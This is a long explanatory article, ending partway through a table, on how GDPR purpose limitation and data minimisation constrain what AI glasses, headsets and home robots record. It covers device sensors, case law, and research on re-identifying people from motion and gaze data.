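# GDPR purpose limitation and data minimisation as limits on what AI glasses, headsets and home robots record

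## What do AI glasses, headsets and home robots sense, and what does the GDPR ask of them?

AI glasses, mixed-reality headsets and home robots are consumer devices that connect cameras, microphones and motion sensors to an AI assistant. The assistant uses the sensor data to, for example, read a menu aloud to the wearer of the glasses, pin a virtual screen to a real wall, or steer a robot's gripper towards a cup. In the European Union, the main law on such recordings is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Two of its principles limit what a device may record and what a company may do with the recordings. Purpose limitation requires companies to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation requires them to process only personal data that is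 adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose.

Legislators wrote both principles for all kinds of personal data, from a dentist's files to a search engine's logs, and neither mentions sensors. How much they restrict a given device depends on which sensors it has, when they run, what the assistant needs each one for, and where the output goes.

### Three families of device

Regulators have written more about smart glasses than about headsets or home robots. The *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) defines them broadly, as wearable devices that often look like regular glasses and contain computing features such as cameras, microphones, speakers and AI software. It comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities agree common guidance. The CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium that the French data protection authority published with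 its G7 counterparts, sorts them into four types. Basic models play music and handle phone calls, mostly without AI. Standard models, the most common among consumers, add a voice assistant and often a camera. Augmented-reality models also have a small screen, and mixed-reality models let virtual objects interact with the physical surroundings.

The current market spans much of that range. In September 2026, Meta launched audio-only glasses alongside a third generation of its Ray-Ban camera glasses (Schoon, *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs*, 2026). In November, Google announced glasses with a 12-megapixel camera and hands-free access to Gemini, its AI model (Izadi, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*, 2026).

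The camera in such glasses takes photos and videos for the wearer to keep and supplies images for the assistant to interpret. According to *Smart glasses*, by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), the wearer can, for example, ask which building is ahead, have a sign or menu read out, or get the next step of a route. The microphones pick up voice commands, phone calls and speech for translation. The EDPB points out that advanced microphones can also pick up background conversations that don't involve the wearer. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure how the head moves and turns. Satellite positioning, in the glasses or the phone, provides the location for directions. Some models also have sensors for heart rate or breathing.

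These sensors do not all need to run at the same time. A device that responds to a spoken wake phrase has to listen continuously, typically by storing a few seconds of sound and then overwriting them. The camera can stay off until the wearer presses a button or asks a question, but in a live mode it supplies images for as long as the conversation lasts.

A mixed-reality headset has less freedom to switch anything off. It covers the eyes and shows virtual objects inside a view of the real room, so its software must know at every instant where the head is and what surrounds it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Extended Reality Technology & Data Flows*, a guide from a US think tank, goes through the sensors one by one:

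- A motion unit measures the speed, direction and orientation of the device.
- Outward-facing cameras capture the room, including people, belongings and obstacles in it, and mapping software turns the images into a model of the space. The same cameras can follow the wearer's hands.
- Inward-facing cameras look at the eyes. Gaze direction lets the wearer select a button by looking at it, and lets the headset draw sharply only the part of the picture at which the eye points. An iris or retina scan can also unlock the device.
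- Microphones carry speech and, in some headsets, help to map the room and make sound effects realistic.

Some systems also track the feet, chest, elbows and knees, as well as respiration, heart rate and even neural signals, according to *Extended reality*, Bernardo's briefing for the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees the EU's own institutions.

Home robots range from vacuum cleaners to machines with arms, some of them humanoid. To locate walls and track where it has already been, a robot vacuum measures distances with a laser scanner (lidar) or estimates them from camera images, and counts the turns of its wheels. It builds a floor plan that it keeps between cleaning runs. A front camera helps it recognise cables, shoes or pets. A robot that handles objects needs several cameras and depth sensors to find a cup, joint sensors to place the hand, force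 or touch sensors to grip without breaking anything, and microphones for instructions. On some models, a remote human operator can look through the cameras and take over when the software fails. Unlike glasses or a headset, a robot is not worn, so it can film residents and guests in rooms where its owner is not present.

The three kinds of device therefore differ in how much sensing their basic function requires. Camera glasses can perform most of their tasks using single images taken on request. A home robot must sense while it moves, but not while it sits on its charger. A headset must track movement continuously, because a picture that lags behind the wearer's head makes them sick.

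A small calculation shows how much data that means. Suppose a headset tracks the head and both hands. For each of the three it records a position in space, which takes three numbers, and an orientation, which commonly takes four. That makes 21 numbers per reading. At 90 readings a second, an hour of use produces

3 × 7 × 90 × 3,600 = 6,804,000 numbers,

or about 6.8 million. Some systems measure far more often: Bernardo gives an upper rate of 1,000 readings a second, at which the same three objects would yield about 76 million numbers an hour. As computer files, though, these streams are small. At four bytes per number, the 6.8 million take up about 27 megabytes, roughly as much as half a minute of high-definition video. A company can keep all of it at almost no cost, so if anything is to hold collection back, it will have to be law or design.

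Opinions differ on whether the GDPR can limit what these devices record. Bernardo considers processing on this scale "difficult to reconcile" with data minimisation and purpose limitation. The Future of Privacy Forum holds that limits on collection are "often impractical" because headsets need a great deal of data to work safely, and it emphasises safeguards for the data once collected. Both can be right about the hardware. A headset may need every reading for a fiftieth of a second and have no use for it a minute later, so much depends on what happens to the data after it is collected.

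### The path of a recording

When a wearer looks at a restaurant menu and asks the glasses to translate it, the image sensor captures a frame, which may include the people at the next table, and the microphones capture the question. Both go into the glasses' memory. The frame can disappear from that memory within moments if the wearer only wanted an answer, but it stays if the wearer took a photo.

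Glasses have small batteries and weak processors, so they usually send what they capture to a paired phone. *Warby Parker sets November 12 preorder date for smart glasses* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in Google's new glasses, Gemini processes camera and microphone input through a connected phone and replies through the speakers, because the glasses have no display. A phone can run smaller AI models by itself. Engineers call processing "on-device" when the glasses, headset, robot or paired phone computes the result without sending the raw data to a server.

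Larger models run on the provider's servers, so the phone sends the image and the question over the internet, and the server sends back the translation. The server may also keep a copy. The CNPD lists storage, synchronisation and analysis as reasons for sending recordings to the cloud, and adds that users often do not notice this transfer.

Two further steps may follow, neither of which is needed to translate the menu. A human reviewer, often at a contractor, may look at the image and the answer to check the translation or label what the picture shows. The CNIL compendium cites a growing number of reports that such workers may see extremely intimate footage. The labelled image may then enter a training set, the examples developers use to adjust a model's parameters. Deleting the image after training does not undo its effect on the model.

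A recording can stop at any of these steps. Two products with the same sensors could capture the same scene, and one could discard the frame on the glasses while the other keeps it for training. The GDPR applies to each step.

### The vocabulary of the GDPR

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers personal data, meaning any information about a living person whom someone can identify, directly or indirectly, even without a name. This includes a bystander's face in a video and head movements that a company stores under the wearer's account. Processing means doing anything with such data, including collecting, storing, analysing, sending or deleting it. Even holding an image in memory for a second is processing, although the short duration may count in the company's favour when an authority weighs the effect on people.

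The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and it carries most of the GDPR's duties. Those who make these decisions together are joint controllers. A processor handles data for a controller, on its instructions, as a cloud host or labelling contractor typically does. With glasses, the controller may be the wearer, the manufacturer, the provider of the AI service or several of them, depending on the use.

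Every controller needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Article 6 lists six, and companies mostly use three of them for consumer devices. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Contract covers processing that is necessary to deliver what the person has signed up for. Legitimate interest allows processing without consent if it is necessary for an interest that the affected people's rights do not outweigh. Wearers can sign a contract or tap a consent button, but bystanders, the people recorded by someone else's device, normally do neither, so companies that want to process their data tend to rely on legitimate interest.

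Article 9 prohibits processing special-category data unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent. Special-category data includes data on health, beliefs, sexual life and similar matters, and biometric data used to identify someone.

The household exemption excludes an individual's purely personal or household activity from the GDPR. The EDPB's examples are sharing a video with one family member and using the glasses for translation in a private setting. The exemption is narrow and covers only the individual. The companies that supply the device or the AI service remain subject to the GDPR even when the customer is exempt.

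Alongside the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive applies to devices that connect to the internet. The CNIL compendium notes that, for glasses, the directive requires a company to get consent before it stores information on a user's device or reads it from there. Consent is not needed for what is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has expressly requested.

### The wording of the two principles

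Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles that all processing of personal data must respect. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reproduces them in *Data Protection Principles*. Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b), controllers may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Further processing for archiving in the public interest, for scientific or historical research or for statistics does not count as incompatible if the controller applies the safeguards of Article 89(1).

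The provision requires the controller to choose and state a purpose before the first recording. The controller may later use the recording for something else only if the new use is compatible with that purpose. Lawyers call this the compatibility test, and Article 6(4) lists factors for applying it.

Under the data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c), a controller may process only data that is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its stated purposes. The provision sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum sampling rate, and does not list permitted sensors. What is necessary depends on the purpose, which links data minimisation to purpose limitation. If the purpose is to translate a menu, one image of the menu is necessary and the preceding hour of video is not. If the purpose is "to improve our services", it is hard to name any data the company would have to leave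 out. Because the data must also be adequate, a controller may need to collect enough to do the job properly, such as enough for a robot to tell a toddler from a cushion.

A company must have a legal basis for processing personal data and also comply with purpose limitation and data minimisation. Even with the wearer's consent, it may not collect more than the stated purpose needs. Under Article 5(2), the controller must also be able to demonstrate compliance, so a company that cannot explain why it needs a sensor stream would struggle to meet this requirement. The maximum fine for breaching the principles is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

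### Who interprets the law

Words such as "specified" and "necessary" leave much room for interpretation. Day to day, data protection authorities interpret them. These are the independent regulators that enforce the GDPR in each member state (Germany also has regional ones). They handle complaints, investigate, order companies to change or stop their processing, and impose fines.

A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one national regulator, its lead authority, in the country of its main EU establishment. For Google, Meta and Apple that country is Ireland. The lead authority sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and if they raise objections it does not accept, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. A manufacturer with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national regulator can act against it separately.

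Most of what the EDPB publishes is of another kind. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists guidelines on pseudonymisation and on blockchain, opinions on draft Commission decisions, a joint opinion on a bill and a statement made in Helsinki. Above all the authorities stands the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets the GDPR when national courts refer questions to it. The legal force of these texts varies a good deal:

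| Text | Who issues it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment interpreting the GDPR | CJEU | Binds authorities and national courts throughout the EU |
| Decision against a company | National authority | Binds that company, which can challenge it in court |
| Dispute decision | EDPB | Binds the authorities involved in the case |
| Opinion on an authority's draft measure | EDPB | The authority must take "utmost account" of it; departing from it can lead to a binding decision |
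| Guidelines | EDPB | Not binding, but authorities generally follow them |
| Statements, briefings, advice to users | EDPB, EDPS, national authorities | Not binding |

The EDPB's text on smart glasses, adopted on 13 October 2026, belongs in the bottom row, and the EDPB itself calls its contents "preliminary reflections". The G7 compendium and the Luxembourg guidance have no more legal force. These documents are good evidence of how regulators are likely to approach a case, but a company can still argue in court that they are wrong.

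The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would, among other things, narrow the definition of personal data. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and want to keep the existing definition. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, the European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the governments and the Commission. Until they agree on one, the GDPR's existing wording applies.

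## What can gaze, motion and room data reveal, and does the law treat them as sensitive?

A headset's motion tracking produces 6.8 million numbers an hour but records no name, face or voice. Researchers have used such numbers to identify individuals among more than 50,000 people and, with far less success, to infer their health and politics. How well these methods work matters legally because the GDPR covers the data only if someone could identify the person it came from, and its stricter rules for special-category data apply only to certain kinds of information.

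The most complete overview is *SoK* (2026), a September review by Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues of 134 papers on motion data in extended reality (virtual, augmented and mixed reality). In 62 of the papers, researchers tried to extract private information from the data, and in 49 of those they tried to recognise the person. Eight papers dealt with health or bodily signals, eight with demographics, seven with mental and emotional states, and three with behaviour or preferences (some covered several). Much more research therefore supports the claim that a headset can recognise its wearer than the claim that it can diagnose them.

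### Recognising people by how they move

Later papers often cite *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023), by Nair, Guo and colleagues. The team obtained about 2.7 million recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a game about slicing oncoming blocks in time to music. The players had uploaded the recordings to a public leaderboard, where others could check their scores. Each recording contained the position and orientation of the player's head and both hands.

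The researchers trained a model on five minutes of motion per player and tested it on separate sessions, nearly always from a different day. The model identified the right player 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of motion, 73.20% from ten seconds, and about 48% from two seconds.

Body size explains part of this. Singling out one person among 55,541 takes about 15.8 bits of information (log₂ 55,541), or about sixteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions. According to Nair and colleagues, eight features that mostly reflect height and arm length supplied about 12 bits, enough to tell apart 2¹² = 4,096 people. The rest had to come from how people move, so hiding users' height would not make them anonymous.

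The test favoured the model in some ways. The model only had to choose among people in its training data, all playing the same game, and it also had data on the blocks they were hitting. Practice also made players easier to recognise, with accuracy above 99.5% for those with 100 or more recordings.

Recognition gets worse under less uniform conditions. In *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (2024), Miller, Nair and colleagues used recordings of 183 people who met in virtual reality once a week for eight weeks, mostly to hold discussions and build things. From about five minutes of motion, their model recognised 72% of people when it had trained on other parts of the same sessions. When it had trained on the first six weeks and was tested on the last two, the figure was 49%. This rose to 78% when the model had two full sessions of about 25 minutes each to work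 from.

Switching apps can reduce identification accuracy more than testing on data from a different week. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (Baldoni, Benhamadi and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 people who each played two of four commercial games. A model trained on one game and tested on the other identified the player correctly less than 30% of the time. For *BehaVR* (2023), Jarin, Cui and colleagues recorded the body motion, gaze, hand joints and facial expressions of 20 people using 20 apps. How well a model identified people in an app it had not seen depended on whether the activity resembled something in the training data.

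| Study | People | Difference between training and test | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues | 55,541 | Another session of the same game | 94% | 0.002% |
| Miller and colleagues | 183 | None, same sessions | 72% | 0.5% |
| Miller and colleagues | 183 | Later weeks | 49% | 0.5% |
| Jarin and colleagues | 20 | New app, similar activity | 70–100% | 5% |
| Jarin and colleagues | 20 | New app, different activity | 5–40% | 5% |
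| Baldoni and colleagues | 30 per pair of games | Another game | under 30% | 3% |

The last column matters because an accuracy figure means little without the size of the pool, as Ibragimov and colleagues point out. Recognising 49% of 183 people is a strong result. The 5% at the bottom of the BehaVR range is what random guessing would achieve.

Better methods may narrow these gaps. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) summarises one study that reached 78.5% accuracy across five games, and another in which error rates stayed between 1.4% and 7.8% when people switched between headset models. But in a field study it also cites, accuracy fell from 86% to 71% over time.

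These results come from headsets, mostly used with a controller in each hand. Camera glasses measure only the head's movement, so their motion data probably reveals less. A home robot's camera can see the whole body, and researchers were recognising people from videos of their walk long before consumer headsets existed.

### From movement to personal traits

For *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players about their bodies, backgrounds, habits and health. They reduced 50 of the answers to two groups each, such as old and young, and trained a separate model for each answer to predict a player's group from the same kind of head and hand motion recording. Every test had equal numbers from both groups, so random guessing would be right half the time.

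For 41 of the 50 traits, the models beat chance by a statistically significant margin. Luck alone would have produced two or three such results. The size of the margin varied greatly, however:

| Trait | Correct per player | Special category under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 86.7% | No |
| Age | 78.3% | No |
| Ethnicity | 70.0% | Yes |
| Income | 68.8% | No |
| Mental disability | 63.0% | Yes, health |
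| Physical disability | 62.0% | Yes, health |
| Political orientation | 58.0% | Yes |
| Past Covid infection | 55.0%, not significant | Yes, health |

The models were worst at guessing the traits that the law protects most, apart from ethnicity. The 62% result is also poor evidence about any one player. Suppose 10% of players have a physical disability and the model is right 62% of the time, both for them and for everyone else. Among 1,000 players, it would flag 62 of the 100 with a disability and 342 of the 900 without. Only 62 of the 404 flagged players, about 15%, would have a disability, compared with 10% of all players. An advertiser working with millions of users might still find that useful.

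Nair and colleagues also acknowledge that the traits were self-reported, over 80% of respondents were male, and everyone played the same game. Some results are probably indirect, because a model that can estimate age from motion will also predict fairly well who has never married.

### Eyes

Cameras facing the wearer's eyes take pictures of them, and software computes gaze direction from those pictures. Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026) note in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* that researchers have recognised people from both the pictures and the gaze direction.

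Eye images carry a more obvious risk than gaze direction, because the texture of an iris is about as distinctive as a fingerprint. *ImmerIris* (2025) presents 540,540 eye images of 546 volunteers, taken with a general-purpose headset to help develop iris recognition. A company that keeps such images, and not only the gaze direction, can readily use them to identify people.

Gaze direction can also identify people, but more conditions apply. In *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*, Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024) used recordings of 9,202 people who followed a jumping dot in a headset with tracking comparable to the Meta Quest Pro's. All three list Meta's Reality Labs as an affiliation. They mainly tested login, in which the headset compares the wearer with a single stored profile. With 20 seconds of gaze data, their best model wrongly rejected the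 real owner 2.4% of the time when set to accept only one impostor in 50,000.

This performance depended heavily on the slight angle between the line along which a person looks and the line through the centres of the eyeball and pupil, which varies from person to person. At the same strictness, a model with only the left eye's line of sight wrongly rejected the real owner 99.2% of the time. Using both eyes' lines of sight lowered this to 93.1%, and adding the second line for each eye lowered it to 17.7%. Longer training and combining several models reduced the error further. An app that receives only a gaze direction therefore probably holds a much weaker identifier than the headset maker, which also has the calibration data.

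Finding one person in a crowd is harder than checking a login, since each additional person adds another chance of a false match. Lohr and colleagues roughly estimate that their model would do no better than guessing once the crowd reached about 148,000. They also cite earlier work in which gaze patterns stayed recognisable for as long as three years. Researchers can now test this on headset data too, using a public dataset that follows 407 people over 26 months, described in *Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking for continuous authentication in virtual reality* (2025).

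Claims about what gaze reveals beyond identity go further than the evidence. *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality*, a survey by Bozkir, Özdel and colleagues (2023), lists gender and sexual preferences among the things that eye movements can expose, provided the gaze data comes with information about what the person was looking at. Others often omit this condition. Gaze angles might indicate attraction when matched to photographs of men and women, but they reveal little about it on their own.

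*Privacy Implications of Eye Tracking in Mixed Reality* (Hosfelt and Shadowen, 2020), a short paper from Mozilla, cites psychological studies on autism, anxiety, depression and sexual orientation. Researchers in this field usually show chosen images to selected groups and compare their average responses. An average difference between groups in a laboratory does not mean that a headset can diagnose an individual wearer during a game of chess. Judging by its title, the study cited for sexual orientation is about "love and sexual desire", not orientation.

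A measurement that differs on average between groups may still be weak evidence of which group a person belongs to. Hosfelt and Shadowen give the average distance between the pupils as 64.0 millimetres for men and 61.7 for women. The standard deviations are about 3.5 millimetres, so the two ranges largely overlap.

Their commercial scenarios are conjecture, and they present them as such. In one, an advertiser knows that a user is anxious and so claims that a deal is about to run out. In another, a seller sees a user's pupils widen in hesitation and improves the offer. Pupils do widen with uncertainty, according to a study they cite, but they also react to light, and a headset is a light source a few centimetres from the eye.

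Recognising people from their motion and gaze is well established, at least within one activity and over a period of weeks. One large study of one game provides evidence that some physical and demographic traits can also be inferred. There is much less evidence that health, sexual orientation or emotion can be inferred in everyday use, but there are also few studies, which is a reason not to rule such inferences out.

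### Rooms and first-person video

In the study of personal traits, head and hand motion did not reveal the size of the player's room. Cameras and depth sensors record the room itself, so nobody needs to infer its size from motion.

A robot vacuum's floor plan shows a home's size and number of rooms, and a series of plans shows when someone rearranges the rooms. A headset's 3D model of a room may add the shape of a cot, a second bed or a wheelchair. Video adds what a visitor could see or read, such as the name on an envelope, the label on a pill bottle, a prayer mat, a laptop screen or the people on the sofa. Egocentric video, filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, seldom shows the wearer's face, but it shows their hands, their route through the home and roughly what holds their attention.

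A sparse map stored in place of images can still reveal what a room looks like. Mapping software often stores a cloud of points, each with a numerical description of its surroundings, so that the device can find its position again. In 2019, Pittaluga and colleagues showed that a neural network can reconstruct recognisable pictures of a scene from such a cloud.

Room data also concern more people than motion data, which describe the person wearing the headset. A scan of the living room describes everybody who lives there, and may also capture a guest's name on the label of a pill bottle.

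### When a stream without a name is personal data

Gaze or motion data stored under a customer's account are clearly personal data. The question is harder when the recipient, such as an app developer or a research contractor, has no account details. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, data are personal if anyone has means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, including by singling them out. Relevant factors include the cost and time needed to identify someone and the available technology.

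The CJEU had developed this test in 2016 in *Breyer* (C-582/14), under the GDPR's predecessor. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing visitors' dynamic IP addresses, numbers that an internet provider assigns temporarily. The website operator could not link a number to a name, but the internet provider could. The Court held that the address was personal data for the operator if the operator had legal means to obtain the missing information, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack. It would not be personal data if the law prohibited identifying the visitor, or if doing so took so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification was insignificant in practice.

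*EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), of September 2025, applies the same reasoning to data passed to someone else. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the key. The EDPS considered the comments personal data in Deloitte's hands too. The Court held that this was not automatic, because coded data are personal for a recipient only if that recipient can reasonably identify the people. The board had the key, so the comments were always personal data for the board. It therefore had to tell people at the time of collection that Deloitte might receive their comments, whether or not the comments would be personal data for Deloitte.

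If a headset maker sends a developer a week of motion recordings labelled with random codes instead of names, the recordings remain personal data for the headset maker, which has to name the developer, or at least that type of recipient, in its privacy notice. Whether they are personal data for the developer depends on what other recordings it can obtain. Most coded data can be traced to a name only with the key that matches codes to people, but for motion data, another recording of the same person can serve as the key.

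Such recordings exist. The Beat Saber players had put theirs on a public website, attached to their profiles. The effort is not disproportionate either. Nair and colleagues trained their identification model in about twelve hours on ten servers, and recognising a player then took less than a second. A developer with recordings of the same game would struggle to argue that the risk of identification is insignificant. If the only available recording came from a different kind of app several months earlier, the figures from Jarin and colleagues and Miller and colleagues would support calling the risk insignificant.

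The answer can also change while the data sit on a server. Recognition methods improve, people upload more recordings, and under a 2023 judgment on vehicle identification numbers (C-319/22), data can become personal when their holder makes them available to someone who is able to identify the person. A developer would be unwise to treat a motion archive as anonymous for good because it was anonymous in the year of collection. (The Digital Omnibus would write a version of the recipient-by-recipient approach into the GDPR.)

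Singling out does not require a name, either. If the developer's software matches today's anonymous player to one who spent a lot last week, and raises the price, it has singled out that person.

### When motion or gaze becomes biometric data

Gaze and motion data can identify people, but two separate conditions keep some of it from counting as biometric data under Article 9.

Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing, relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Behavioural characteristics include how someone walks, moves their eyes or moves their arms. The requirement of "specific technical processing" excludes raw data. Under Recital 51, for example, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that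 allow unique identification or authentication.

Article 9(1) covers biometric data only when a controller processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". A motion stream used only to move an avatar's arms does not meet this condition, even if a researcher could recognise the player from it. The stream meets the condition once a company converts it into a template and compares it with stored templates. This includes comparison for an ordinary login, because the definition of biometric data covers data that "confirm" an identity as well as data that establish one.

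The EDPB applied this reasoning to cameras in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. In its view, a shop that estimates customers' age and gender to choose an advertisement is not using biometric data within the meaning of Article 9, as long as it creates no templates to identify anyone. The same would apply to glasses that count the people in a room. Glasses that identify people by their faces are different, because the software normally has to compute a template for each face it checks, including those of strangers who are in no database and have not agreed to this.

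One could object that this makes protection depend on the company's intentions. Unlike a fingerprint reader, which identifies people by design, a gaze log can be used as an identifier at any later time, and outsiders cannot see when that happens. The objection has some force, but if the mere possibility of identification were enough to make data biometric, every holiday photo on a company's server would qualify, which would contradict Recital 51.

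### Sensitive by inference

Article 9 also covers data that *reveal* ethnic origin, political opinions or beliefs, and data *concerning* health, sex life or sexual orientation. These categories apply even when the data are not used to identify anyone, so gaze, motion or room data that fall outside the biometric rule may still be covered because of what someone can infer from them.

The leading case is C-184/20, decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Article 9 does not list a partner's name, but readers can deduce from it whether the person lives with a man or a woman. The Court held that publishing data that indirectly disclose sexual orientation amounts to processing special-category data.

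Two later judgments go further. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), which concerned Meta's tracking of people on other companies' websites and apps, the Court found it irrelevant whether the sensitive information was correct or whether the company was looking for it. The Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though customers may be buying for someone else.

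A literal reading of these judgments would bring almost all continuous sensing under Article 9. First-person video will sooner or later include a pill bottle, a headscarf or a same-sex couple holding hands, and nobody can separate these from the rest at the moment of recording. Motion data also predict ethnicity better than chance. Companies would then usually need explicit consent, because neither a contract nor a legitimate interest is enough under Article 9. Bystanders on the street could practically never give it, so a company could hardly process any outdoor footage. This reading would also treat a 58% guess at someone's politics the same as a party's membership list.

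The opposite reading, that data become sensitive only when someone draws the inference, would let a company collect everything under the ordinary rules, keep it for years, and come under Article 9 only when it ran the analysis. Users would have little chance of noticing. When Jarin and colleagues checked the 100 most popular virtual-reality apps on the games platform Steam in 2023, 60 had a privacy policy, and only ten of those mentioned sensor data. This reading is also hard to reconcile with C-184/20, in which the ethics commission had only published a name, without drawing any conclusion about anyone's sexual orientation.

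The EDPB's 2020 guidelines take an intermediate position. Under them, footage of a person in a wheelchair is not in itself special-category data, but it becomes so if the controller processes it to deduce something about health. The guidelines predate all three judgments, and the first of these points now looks less certain.

Most of this can be reconciled. In the three cases, an ordinary reader could easily infer the sensitive fact from the data: an orientation from a partner's name, an illness from a medicine, and an interest in men from a visit to a dating site for gay men. None of the cases concerned a sensor stream. A motion log reveals nothing about disability until someone trains a model on a thousand survey responses, and even then the inference is poor. So it seems reasonable to apply Article 9 when the sensitive fact is plain to anyone who sees the recording, or when the controller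 or a likely recipient sets out to infer it, however inaccurate the result. The ordinary rules would still govern a raw stream that reveals something sensitive only through a model that nobody involved has or plans to build.

That is an interpretation, and the CJEU could well choose a stricter one. First-person video also remains a problem under this interpretation, because it shows many facts that are plain to anyone. But purpose limitation and data minimisation apply to every sensor reading, whether or not it falls under Article 9.

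### One gaze log, three uses

When a headset records where both eyes point 72 times a second and stores the readings under the wearer's account, those readings are personal data regardless of what the company does with them. Whether they are also special-category data depends on how they are used.

When the company uses the gaze log only to render the picture more sharply where the wearer is looking, it identifies nobody. The log is therefore not biometric data under Article 9, and the company can rely on its contract with the wearer to process it. Storing the log with a record of what was on the screen no longer serves rendering, and according to Bozkir and colleagues, gaze begins to reveal sensitive traits when combined with such a record.

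For login, the company runs the log through a model. In the system of Lohr and colleagues, the model condenses 20 seconds of gaze from both eyes, or 11,520 numbers, into a profile of 128 numbers. The headset later compares new profiles with the stored one. This is unique identification under Articles 4(14) and 9, so the company will normally need explicit consent. For that consent to be freely given, the company has to offer another way to log in, such as a PIN. It can delete the 11,520 numbers once it has the profile.

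Suppose an employer uses the headset for safety training and scores each trainee's attention by how long they looked at the emergency switch. The employer already knows who each trainee is and does not use the score to identify them, so the biometric rule does not apply. Attention is also not on the list in Article 9. The employer still needs a legal basis, and consent is a doubtful one because employees often cannot refuse freely. If the employer uses the scores to look for signs of an attention disorder or early dementia, it is processing health data. On the reasoning in *Meta Platforms*, that holds even if the scores are wrong.

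## What counts as a purpose for an assistant that can do almost anything?

The rules for a gaze log depend on whether it is used for rendering, login or medical screening, so the purpose the company has stated matters a great deal. A fitness band's maker can easily state a purpose in advance. But an assistant that answers questions about anything in view has no obvious single purpose, and its provider may be tempted to state one that covers everything.

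### Specified, explicit and legitimate

*Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (C-77/21, 2022), usually called *Digi*, was a dispute between a Hungarian internet provider and the national data protection authority. The CJEU explained that a controller must identify its purposes no later than when it collects the data, state them clearly, and choose purposes that make the processing lawful under Article 6.

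The judgment leaves open how detailed a purpose has to be. The fullest guidance is still opinion WP203 by the Article 29 Working Party (2013), the group of national authorities that the EDPB later replaced. The Working Party was interpreting the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the relevant wording is nearly the same. It considered a purpose *specified* if it was detailed enough to show which processing falls within it and which does not. It listed "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as purposes that are usually too vague.

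Suppose a headset maker gives "improving users' experience" as its purpose. That would cover storing gaze data to find menu buttons that people overlook, filming living rooms to learn how large they are, and analysing voices for signs of irritation. Users therefore cannot predict what the company will do, and an authority cannot check whether the company needs the data. A narrower purpose, such as "finding out which menu buttons users overlook", would cover only gaze data recorded while a menu is open.

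A purpose is *explicit* if the company states it clearly enough that users, regulators and its own staff all understand it the same way. A purpose that is hard to find in a long document does not meet this test. In one of the EDPB's examples, a voice assistant requires an account that also covers email, cloud storage and social media, and users must accept a 30-page privacy policy for all of them. The EDPB considers this a breach of the GDPR's transparency rules.

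A *legitimate* purpose must have a legal basis under the GDPR and also comply with the rest of the law. Suppose a company sells an app that makes glasses secretly record colleagues, and describes it openly. The purpose would be specified and explicit, but it would not be legitimate in Germany, for instance, where secretly recording private conversations is a crime.

"Helping the user with whatever they ask" is too broad to limit what a device records, as is "improving users' experience", though it sounds more concrete. The wearer might ask who just spoke, which requires the microphones to be running, or "what is that?", which requires a camera image and perhaps gaze direction. They might ask whether they seem stressed, which justifies a heart-rate sensor, or what the waiter said an hour ago, which justifies keeping the audio. This purpose could therefore justify running every sensor all the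 time. The user's consent does not solve the problem, because Article 6 recognises consent only for "one or more specific purposes".

### Splitting the service into parts

Regulators have dealt with this by treating an assistant as several activities, each with its own purpose. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) distinguish four common ones: carrying out requests, improving the service, recognising the speaker, and building a profile of the user for personalised content or advertising. The EDPB wrote them with smart speakers and phones in mind, but the categories carry over to glasses:

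| Purpose | Possible example on glasses | Legal basis, in the EDPB's view |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out requests | Translating a menu when asked | Usually the contract with the user |
| Improving the service | A reviewer corrects a bad translation, which then goes into a training set | Generally not the contract, so another basis such as consent |
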